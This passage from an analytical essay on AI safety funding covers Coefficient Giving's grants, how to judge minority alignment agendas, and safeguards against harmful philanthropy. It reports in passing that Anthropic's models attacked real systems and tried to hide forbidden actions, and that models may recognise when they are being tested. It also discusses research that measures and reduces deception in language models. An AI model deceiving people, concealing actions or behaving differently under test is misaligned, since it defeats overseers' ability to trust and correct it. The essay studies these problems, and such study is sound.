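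In July 2026 Coefficient Giving agreed to give Resolution $160 million. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). According to Resolution, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to outside researchers and shared services.

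The new grant is more than 1,000 times as large as Timaeus's first funding, and nearly as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2024. A once-marginal group can attract a lot of money within three years, but Timaeus had help. Irving had an excellent reputation and brought an established team, and Coefficient Giving's budget was growing very fast.

Coefficient Giving decided on the grant a few weeks after Resolution launched, and neither condition on the remaining $52 million depends on a scientific result, so the grant is not evidence that the research works. Resolution's founders acknowledge that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models.

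Putting many bets in one organisation also has drawbacks. Resolution plans to give each research director substantial independence, and it expects ideas to spread faster between teams that work together. But if its automated research goes wrong, or Coefficient Giving loses confidence in it, all the teams will suffer at once. The founders also admit that they may take experienced researchers from smaller groups, and they don't plan to train people at the start of their careers.

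### Whether the portfolio is still contrarian

Working on AI safety is no longer contrarian in itself, because governments and the leading AI companies now pay for it. A contrarian funder has to look for neglected approaches within the field.

The available figures suggest that funders have concentrated on a few kinds of work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* identifies $764 million in individual grants up to mid-2026. About $326 million (43%) went to field-building, which includes large government programmes. Evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, received about $97 million (13%), nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Evaluations and benchmarks also made up 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy published for 2024. Excluding them, its published technical grants fell by about 80% from 2022 to 2024.

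These shares are rough. The same analysis counts only $1 million for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, although it separately lists $50 million of venture capital for Goodfire, a company in that area. It also leaves out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Including that spending would probably shift the total further towards experiments on current models.

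Critics say that Open Philanthropy funded too little theory, so researchers who thought theory was essential took jobs on experimental projects because those had funding. They add that such a large funder can give others the false impression that it has technical research covered. Resolution's founders make a similar complaint about AI companies, where they believe safety research "has collapsed into too few total bets". Companies already have commercial reasons to test and control their products, so philanthropic grants for the same kind of work may achieve little that wouldn't have happened anyway.

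Coefficient Giving's staff mostly blame a shortage of grantmakers and good proposals. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had limited its funding, but said the team was surprised by how few excellent projects it found when it looked for ones it had missed. A spring 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that each new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year.

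A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked how money could be unspent when well-known organisations such as METR and Apollo Research could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups wanted other donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting for staff to review them.

These replies explain why Coefficient Giving didn't spend more, but they don't fully answer the complaint about which approaches it chose. A shortage of staff can itself make a portfolio less contrarian, because funders who are short of time tend to choose work that is easier to judge. A busy grantmaker can recognise the results of an evaluation project, whereas the review of MIRI's theory took one person 100 hours and still ended in doubt.

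Theory may now be getting a larger share of the funding. Besides Resolution, Coefficient Giving has given $10 million to the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. But it also committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Without a full list of the 2026 grants, outsiders can't calculate how much of the total went to theory.

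Both large theory grants went to people with excellent reputations. Researchers without such reputations have fewer places to apply. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small and speculative projects, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. EA Funds, which runs its successor, reports that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

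Other sources of small grants are growing. About 40 "speculators" at the Survival and Flourishing Fund now share a budget of roughly $20 million for quick decisions. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of the S-process, expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The platform also plans to host the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on a minority agenda, AI systems that accept correction from people. But that fund's first round gave grants to only eight of more than 100 applicants, totaling $132,000.

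### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's main response to the shortage of good proposals is to look for people to start new organisations. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* argues that most useful activities in the field may lack a significant project because no promising candidate has applied to run one. Its examples include better security software for AI companies and policy work in neglected countries.

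On 9 September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, an open call for founders with no deadline. Its *Project Tailwind* describes a network of talent scouts, a reward for referring a successful founder, and pitch days with partner organisations. Projects can get $200,000 to $2 million to start, $2–20 million once established, and $20–200 million or more to expand. Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in people who work at leading AI companies.

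Tailwind could solve the problem that Coefficient Giving describes, because a capable engineer is more likely to leave a secure job if a funder has already said what it wants and how much it will pay. It is less suited to finding ideas that the funder has not considered, because Coefficient Giving publishes a list of projects it would like to see and applicants have an obvious reason to choose from it. EA Funds argues that this approach works well for ideas that someone already has in mind, but that open applications bring in projects "nobody thought to ask for". Former employees of AI companies may also favour the approaches they used there, though some will leave because they disagree with those approaches.

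Tailwind's funding minimum could also exclude some contrarian projects. Timaeus's first $140,000 would have been below its lowest tier, and a researcher with an untested theory may need only a year's salary. EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund usually gives less than $150,000, but it started with only about $1 million. Coefficient Giving could fill this gap by reserving $10 million a year, about 1% of its expected AI safety spending in 2026, for small projects that are not on its list.

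## Judging minority alignment agendas

A minority alignment agenda is a research programme in AI alignment that few researchers or major funders back. The history of neural networks is somewhat encouraging for such agendas, because it shows that most experts can be wrong about an approach for decades and that a small group can keep it alive until conditions improve. But alignment researchers work under much less favourable conditions than those neural network researchers did.

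Neural networks had 26 years to prove themselves between 1986, when backpropagation became well known, and 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest. The founders of Resolution, by contrast, plan around the next two to three years, because they think superintelligence may arrive that soon. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast for human-level AI was nine years (MIRI 2024). A 26-year wait would be too long on either view, since an alignment method is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

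Alignment also lacks an agreed measure of success, whereas anyone could count how many photographs a neural network misclassified. A model that behaves well in a safety test may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Reading the model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

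Finally, Hinton's students could show that their method worked with two graphics cards and a public dataset, and companies then adopted it because it made their products better. An alignment method has to reach the few companies that train the most capable models, and they have less reason to adopt it if it costs money or makes a model less useful.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's agent foundations research began with the claim that nobody can reliably align a system much smarter than people without first working out what it means for such a system to have beliefs and goals. Existing mathematics leaves gaps here. Ordinary probability theory, for example, assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It therefore gives the correct value of a distant digit of π a probability of 100%, whereas a sensible reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit would give each of the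 ten possible values about 10%.

Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016, is the programme's best-known answer to this problem. It simulates a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, and treats the prices as probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no efficient strategy can predict the digits of π, the prices for each digit settle near 10%. The result is elegant, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

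Few people work on such questions, partly because there is no benchmark to beat and no product to sell. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed they didn't need it. If the reader is right, slow progress so far is only weak evidence that the problem is too hard, but that doesn't show that agent foundations is the right way to solve it.

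Sceptics doubt that a theory of ideal reasoners will say anything useful about neural networks, which nobody designs to reason in a particular way. Supporters reply that any system may come closer to ideal reasoning as it becomes more capable, however its developers built it. Resolution also predicts that some ideas from agent foundations could improve existing training methods. The sceptics have the better case until someone shows this in a real model.

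MIRI's change of course was not a verdict on this research. The programme that Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, said in 2020 had "largely failed" was a different, engineering-heavy one, which MIRI had made its main focus in 2017. MIRI then kept its agent foundations team at the same size. In 2023 it put policy and communications first because, it said, it had lost hope of technical progress in time, and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected.

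The decision is therefore better evidence of how much time MIRI thought was left than of whether the theory was wrong. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with it. Lisa Thiergart argued that research would be MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and another employee later called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time". By mid-2024, readers of MIRI's newsletter were sending separate good wishes to MIRI and to a "new Agent Foundations team".

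A funder could give such a team three years and access to AI systems that can do the proofs. If by then the team has made no prediction about a trained model that ordinary machine-learning research would have missed, the funder should end its support.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's connections produce the same behaviour. The theory measures this freedom with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. A solution with a low λ is simpler, in the sense that more of the nearby settings work almost as well. For a learner that weighs up all possible settings, the theory says that the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

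n × L + λ × ln(n)

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error.

Suppose a simple solution has an average error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50. The solution with the lower score wins. With 10,000 examples, that is the simple one, which scores about 1,192 against about 1,461. With 100,000 examples, it is the complex one, which scores about 10,576 against about 11,115. The learner switches at around 43,000 examples.

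Timaeus hopes to use this kind of analysis to detect and influence what a network learns during training. This could matter a great deal for safety, because a model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to look honest may get the same training scores. Few people have tried this, partly because the mathematics relies on algebraic geometry, which most machine-learning researchers never study, and partly because companies have been able to improve their models without it.

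In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections). Changes in λ helped divide training into stages, in which the model first learned common word pairs and later learned to continue patterns from earlier in a text. Resolution says that Timaeus has since connected the theory to practical applications in models with billions of parameters. The increase in scale is encouraging, but finding stages of learning is still far from finding a hidden goal.

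The formula describes an idealised learner, whereas companies train networks by making many small corrections, so the two may favour different solutions. The results on small models suggest that the theory is still informative. A deeper problem is that λ measures a solution's complexity, and a dangerous solution can be simple. Resolution partly concedes this, saying that the theory may supply the "knobs" for controlling what a model learns but not the right settings. The hope is that the settings will come from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

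A blind test could show whether the theory is useful for alignment. An independent team would train 50 pairs of models that behave alike in training, with one model in each pair secretly taught to misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Researchers would then use the theory to pick out the bad model in each pair. Someone guessing would pick correctly in 32 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. If the researchers got fewer than 32 right after a fair attempt, or did no better than people with simpler tools, a funder should stop paying for this application of the theory.

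### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the idea of a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. People would write a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must not happen. The AI would propose a way to run the system and supply a proof that the proposal met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

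This approach was neglected for a good reason. Formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) used to take experts years even for modest programs, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. It had worked on a small scale in DARPA's HACMS programme, where verified software on a helicopter withstood sustained attacks by security testers.

Progress in AI has since removed much of this obstacle and undermined ARIA's plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive "by default". ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to an open-source toolkit that helps AI agents produce proofs.

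ARIA later dropped the next stage of its work on power grids and similar systems in favour of cybersecurity. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but *Safeguarded AI*, its updated plan, says that events have proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in the plan that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. She aims to make society more resilient, which is worthwhile but is a retreat from the original hope of controlling the most powerful AI systems.

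The best recent evidence for the method comes from outside the programme. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. These results support ARIA's belief that AI can make verification much cheaper, but they also weaken the case for funding this work, because companies may do much of it anyway.

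A proof is also only as reliable as its assumptions. A controller might provably keep a grid stable in the model and still fail in a flood that the model left out. Ammann accepts that people will have to check the models and specifications carefully, and part of the programme is developing tools to help them. This is a good answer for a firewall, where experts can state fairly precisely what must not happen, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose AI, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of harm.

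The programme is due to end in 2027. A philanthropist should not extend it if by then outside engineers can verify the same systems as cheaply with a general AI model and existing tools such as Lean.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio, a company of more than 160 people, began with consulting and brain-computer interface technology. It now puts consulting profits into what it calls "neglected approaches" to alignment, because it believes the range of plausible solutions is "vast and under-explored". That is a reason to try several unusual ideas, but any one of them may still be poor.

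One of these ideas, self-other overlap, comes from research on empathy. Some neuroscientists have found that the brains of unusually altruistic people respond more similarly to their own distress and to other people's. Deceiving someone requires keeping track of the difference between what one wants for oneself and what one tells the other person. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues therefore proposed making an AI model represent itself and others more similarly. Few machine-learning researchers know the research on empathy, which may be why hardly anyone had tried the idea on language models.

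In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model or a character called Bob wanted to steal something. They measured how much the model's internal activity differed between the two prompts and trained the model to reduce that difference. They then told the model that it wanted to steal an expensive object, and that Bob, a burglar, had asked which of two rooms the object was in. They counted sending Bob to the wrong room as deception.

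| Model | Deception before training | When told to be honest | After training | After training, in a new "treasure hunt" story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The reductions are large, and the two bigger models also stopped deceiving in the treasure hunt, which they had not seen in training. Their scores on a general test fell by about 5%. All three models could still usually distinguish what Bob believed from the information they had.

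But the experiment was so simple that a model would look perfectly honest if it had only learned to name the room with the expensive object. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method with an instruction to be honest, but not with ordinary training on honest answers, which might have worked just as well. The result for Mistral seems sensitive to the set-up, since another version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%.

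A more serious worry is that a capable AI will always know that it is not Bob, because it needs the distinction for ordinary tasks. It could learn to blur the distinction in situations like those in training and still deceive people elsewhere. The best reply is that this method changes how a model represents other people, whereas rewarding honest answers may only teach the model to sound honest. That would be an important advantage, but a story about a burglar can't show whether it is real. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods.

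Those tests should be cheap, since training all three models five times each took about 65 minutes on one processor. A funder could compare the method with ordinary honesty training on a modern model that has a hidden motive to deceive, and drop the method if the two did equally well.

### What happened to interpretability

Interpretability was once marginal too. It is now central to the safety work of several leading companies, although its original aim remains out of reach. Anthropic's team used to focus on explaining neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

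Anthropic had found a complete account hard to produce, but it had pressing uses for partial ones. Its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now help Anthropic monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

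The teams may have given up on the larger aim too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons falls well short of explaining a whole network. But single neurons are already of some use for safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour, although they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

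Interpretability spread because partial successes were useful to companies. Of the four agendas, verification most clearly shares this advantage, since a proof about one piece of software is valuable even if nobody builds a gatekeeper. Singular learning theory may share it if λ predicts something developers care about. A partial theory of ideal reasoning would be much harder to use, so agent foundations depends more on complete success.

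### Whether AI mathematicians favour theory

Resolution argues that theory has become a better investment because AI can now do serious mathematics. Its founders cite AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Resolution also claims that theory makes automated research more reliable, because a mathematical argument provides a second check on ideas tested by experiment. An AI can produce far more ideas than people can check, and an idea may do well in an experiment merely by improving a score.

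Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 methods, of which ten work, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves nine good methods and 99 bad ones, so only 8% of the survivors work. If an independent theoretical check is equally accurate, about eight good methods and ten bad ones remain, and 45% work. But if the theoretical check relies on the same mistaken assumption as the experiment, it may pass 80% of the remaining bad methods. Then only about 9% of the survivors work, barely more than before the second check.

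This risk is considerable, because proofs about neural networks usually rely on simplified models of them. Resolution admits that its proofs will be about "toy" cases and will need experimental tests. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI does not yet match the best researchers at this kind of judgement. A computer can confirm that a theorem about "honesty" follows from the chosen definition of honesty, but not that the definition captures what people mean by the word.

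ARIA stopped funding specialised AI because it expected companies to develop the same capabilities anyway. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, some theoretical work may likewise be a poor use of philanthropic money. A funder should therefore pay mainly for what AI still does badly, such as turning vague worries about alignment into precise questions, and for the computing power to answer them. Resolution's argument is a good reason to fund theorists who can formulate such questions, but it only weakly supports funding theory in general.

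### Dividing $10 million

The following example uses illustrative numbers to divide $10 million among the four agendas in two cases, one where powerful AI arrives in three years and one where it arrives in fifteen. For each agenda, the funder estimates the chance that $1 million would produce a useful result in time, the relative value of that result, and the share of that value that would not exist without the grant. Multiplying these three estimates gives the expected value of the first $1 million.

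| Agenda | Chance of success (3 years / 15 years) | Value of success | Share due to the grant (3 / 15) | Expected value of first $1 million (3 / 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 0.2% / 1.2% | 1,000 | 50% / 50% | 1 / 6 |
| Singular learning theory | 2% / 4% | 400 | 25% / 25% | 2 / 4 |
| Safeguarded AI | 30% / 40% | 100 | 10% / 5% | 3 / 2 |
| Self-other overlap | 1% / 1% | 400 | 50% / 50% | 2 / 2 |

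Agent foundations gains most from extra time because it is furthest from practical use. The share due to the grant is low for singular learning theory because Resolution already has a great deal of money for it. For Safeguarded AI, that share falls over fifteen years because companies would have longer to do the same work themselves. More time makes no difference to self-other overlap in this example, since researchers can test it quickly.

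The example also assumes diminishing returns, so that a grant must be four times as large to do twice as much good. The best split gives each agenda money in proportion to the square of its expected value. For three years, the squares are 1, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 18, so Safeguarded AI gets 9/18 of the money, or $5 million. A funder that considers the two dates equally likely averages the expected values before squaring them.

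| Agenda | AI in 3 years | AI in 15 years | Equal chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | $0.6 million | $6.0 million | $3.9 million |
| Singular learning theory | $2.2 million | $2.7 million | $2.9 million |
| Safeguarded AI | $5.0 million | $0.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Self-other overlap | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | $1.3 million |

A funder who uses the fifteen-year split when AI arrives in three years loses 27% of the value it could have had, and one who makes the opposite mistake loses the same share. A funder who is very unsure about timing can divide the money evenly, giving each agenda $2.5 million, and lose only 6% if AI arrives in three years or 10% if it arrives in fifteen.

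The largest grant, to agent foundations, also depends on the least certain estimate. If the field's fifteen-year chance of success were 0.4% instead of 1.2%, its share would fall from $6 million to $1.4 million, and no available evidence can distinguish between chances that small. The estimate for self-other overlap is much easier to improve. A funder could spend perhaps $100,000 comparing the method with ordinary honesty training before deciding whether to grant the rest of its share.

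## Limiting harm from bold grants

Allocating money by expected value, as in the $10 million example, usually means counting a failed grant as zero. Some failures are worse than that because they harm other people, and a philanthropist, unlike an investor, has to count that harm. For this reason, a commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objects to comparing philanthropy with prospecting for gold, since nobody can find a negative amount of gold.

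A grant can pay for dangerous experiments with viruses, or make AI more capable before anyone knows how to control it. It can also discredit a cause. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a badly run advocacy campaign might set back the policy it promotes.

A weak project can also crowd out a better one. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's work had little to do with superintelligence, it would divert money and attention from groups such as MIRI that worked on the problem directly. OpenAI's work turned out to be highly relevant, and MIRI later raised more money than ever, so this prediction looks poor. But a smaller group could easily lose money and attention this way if its donors believe that someone else is already handling the problem.

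Even a small chance of harm can change a decision. If a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also has a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to 250. Making more grants doesn't help, because it raises the chance of a disaster as well as the chance of a hit. If each of 300 grants has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 95%.

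### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate how, when several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides what happens.

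When any one funder can pay for a project alone, a harmful project can go ahead if just one funder wrongly approves it. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If the true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. As with the optimizer's curse, the problem comes from acting on the highest of several estimates, and it arises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

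One remedy is for each funder to require a higher estimate of a project's value before approving it. If the true values of projects vary as much as the errors in estimating them, a lone funder should approve anything with an estimate above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. Funders can also share their evidence, or vote and accept the result, an approach Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

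This conflicts with Coefficient Giving's principle of not requiring consensus. Many independent funders also give a good but unpopular project more chances to get funded. In the table, each of ten independent funders is assumed to have a 10% chance of approving a given harmful project and a 30% chance of approving a given good one.

| Approvals required | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
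|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Requiring a second approval stops 39 in every 100 harmful projects and 12 in every 100 good ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the rule is worthwhile when the harm from a harmful project is at least a third of the benefit from a good one. It is a bad rule when failure wastes only the grant and success is worth 20 times the grant. Funders can therefore require agreement for dangerous projects and let each funder decide alone on everything else.

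A majority vote would block nearly all the good projects in the table, but it works very well in Bostrom and colleagues' model. Bostrom and colleagues assume that people underestimate a project as often as they overestimate it, so most people recognise a good one. A contrarian funder believes that most people underestimate unusual ideas. If so, the majority will usually be wrong about those ideas.

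Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, because mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, but they note that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may once have kept unilateral action in check, whereas scientists now win prizes for originality. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* counters that the pressure to conform is still strong, and that people who want to stop a project should point to a specific harm. But it accepts that weapons technology needs special caution, and Bostrom and colleagues claim only that their principle is decisive in some situations. Both positions therefore leave room for a rule limited to dangerous work.

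One way to limit harm is to pause only the risky research until there are safety guidelines for it. Biologists did this in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. Other biological research continued, and the pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines in February 1975.

Deciding which projects are dangerous is hard, because the funder most enthusiastic about a project is also likely to think it safe. Funders could agree on a list of risky categories in advance and let any of them flag a project that the list missed. A flag should lead to a review rather than a veto, because if each of ten funders could veto any project and independently had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, together they would block about 65% of good projects.

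Asking for a second approval also works only if funders make different mistakes. If all ten always agreed, a harmful project would go ahead just 10% of the time, but asking another funder would never stop it. AI safety funders often consult the same advisers, so they should get some second opinions from outside their circle.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, eight times its grant to MIRI that October. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it received no shares, but Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership after OpenAI asked about funding for safety research.

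Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the grant money. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations trying to build transformative AI, and thought that working closely with one of them would help make safety research respectable and attract talented people to it. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. It also found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, so it preferred to be in a position to react to events rather than commit to one line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage work on alignment and policy.

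Open Philanthropy's forecast of OpenAI's importance was excellent. But its published case for the grant did not discuss whether the grant might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy also thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership.

Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI when it assessed the organisation. Although it disclosed these ties and also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, two of its own technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

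Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

Critics disagree about how much harm the grant did. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman noted that $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have, and concluded that OpenAI must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement instead. The money may have mattered more than 3% suggests, because $10 million a year was about a third of the roughly $30 million OpenAI spent in 2017. But OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, and Moskovitz has argued that without the grant OpenAI would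 have turned to other investors sooner or received more from its existing donors. If so, the money probably did little to speed up AI.

The endorsement could have had a larger effect. Some critics believe it encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI, where they helped make its models more capable. Many would probably have gone anyway, and it is hard to separate the helpful parts of their work from the harmful ones. Christiano, for example, helped develop RLHF at OpenAI as safety research. The same method later made ChatGPT useful enough to set off a commercial race.

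Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that faster progress in AI is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He also distinguished OpenAI's effect from that of the grant, which let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. The distinction is fair, but directors can rarely say in public what they changed, so outsiders have little evidence of the benefit.

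The events of 2023 support both sides. Directors who worried about safety had enough power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, more than most donors obtain, but they could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2023 its investors and staff had billions of dollars at stake. Elon Musk, who donated about $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, sued over its departure from its nonprofit mission, as Legum (2026) reports in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. A jury rejected the case in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

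Nobody can yet say with confidence whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did more good than harm. Its main weakness was that Open Philanthropy's influence lasted only as long as friendly directors kept their seats, while its endorsement could not be taken back. An outside assessor might have asked in 2017 what would happen to the board's power if OpenAI came to need far more money than donors could give.

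### Who checks the funders

A few dozen people now decide how to spend most of the private money for AI safety, and neither voters nor shareholders can replace them. More than half of the total expected for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving. Researchers who think a large funder has made a mistake may hesitate to say so, because they will probably need its money later.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy explained why it was reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget. The grantee becomes accountable mainly to that funder, and the public may hold the funder responsible for whatever the grantee does. The funder must then choose between giving advice that nobody else balances and leaving the organisation with almost no accountability. The grant to OpenAI largely avoided this problem because OpenAI had other donors, whereas Resolution started with only one.

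Conflicts of interest are common because the field is small. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* notes that Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has become a major funder. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the OpenAI company. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of the field's research, were early investors in Anthropic. Research showing that a company's models are unsafe could cost some of these people or their friends a great deal of money. None of this proves that anyone made a biased decision, and excluding everyone with a connection would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject.

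New donors may not solve the problem. Pillai reports in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion, to a public benefit fund. Even a small part of that would make safety researchers less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But the fund's wealth would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, so it should let people with no stake in the company decide on any grants for evaluating AI companies.

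Open Philanthropy also discloses less about personal ties to grantees than it used to. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that decision-makers consider these ties before approving a grant, but that since August 2017 the organisation has generally not published them. Open Philanthropy also removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that had already been discussed elsewhere or were important for understanding a grant. Readers can still learn about the ties behind the OpenAI grant, but they might never learn of similar ones today. A funder could protect privacy and still publish, for each grant, whether anyone involved had a close tie to the grantee and whether someone without such a tie made the decision.

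### What faster approval does to the safeguards

Coefficient Giving considers how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided, and looks for grants whose worst plausible case is acceptable. This is the right starting point, but the person imagining the worst case is often the person who wants to make the grant. In 2017 it would not have been obvious that a nonprofit AI laboratory would help start a commercial race.

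A second person can catch dangers that a grant's investigator missed. In 2026 Coefficient Giving simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Suppose an investigator overlooks a serious danger 20% of the time. If the second person checks independently and is equally careful, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if the second person relies on the investigator's summary and misses 80% of what the investigator missed, both will miss it 16% of the time. When a decision takes only days, the second person has less time to look beyond the summary.

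The change also comes as the grants are growing. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its staff also encourage grantees to propose bigger plans, which makes it harder for the staff to judge those plans impartially.

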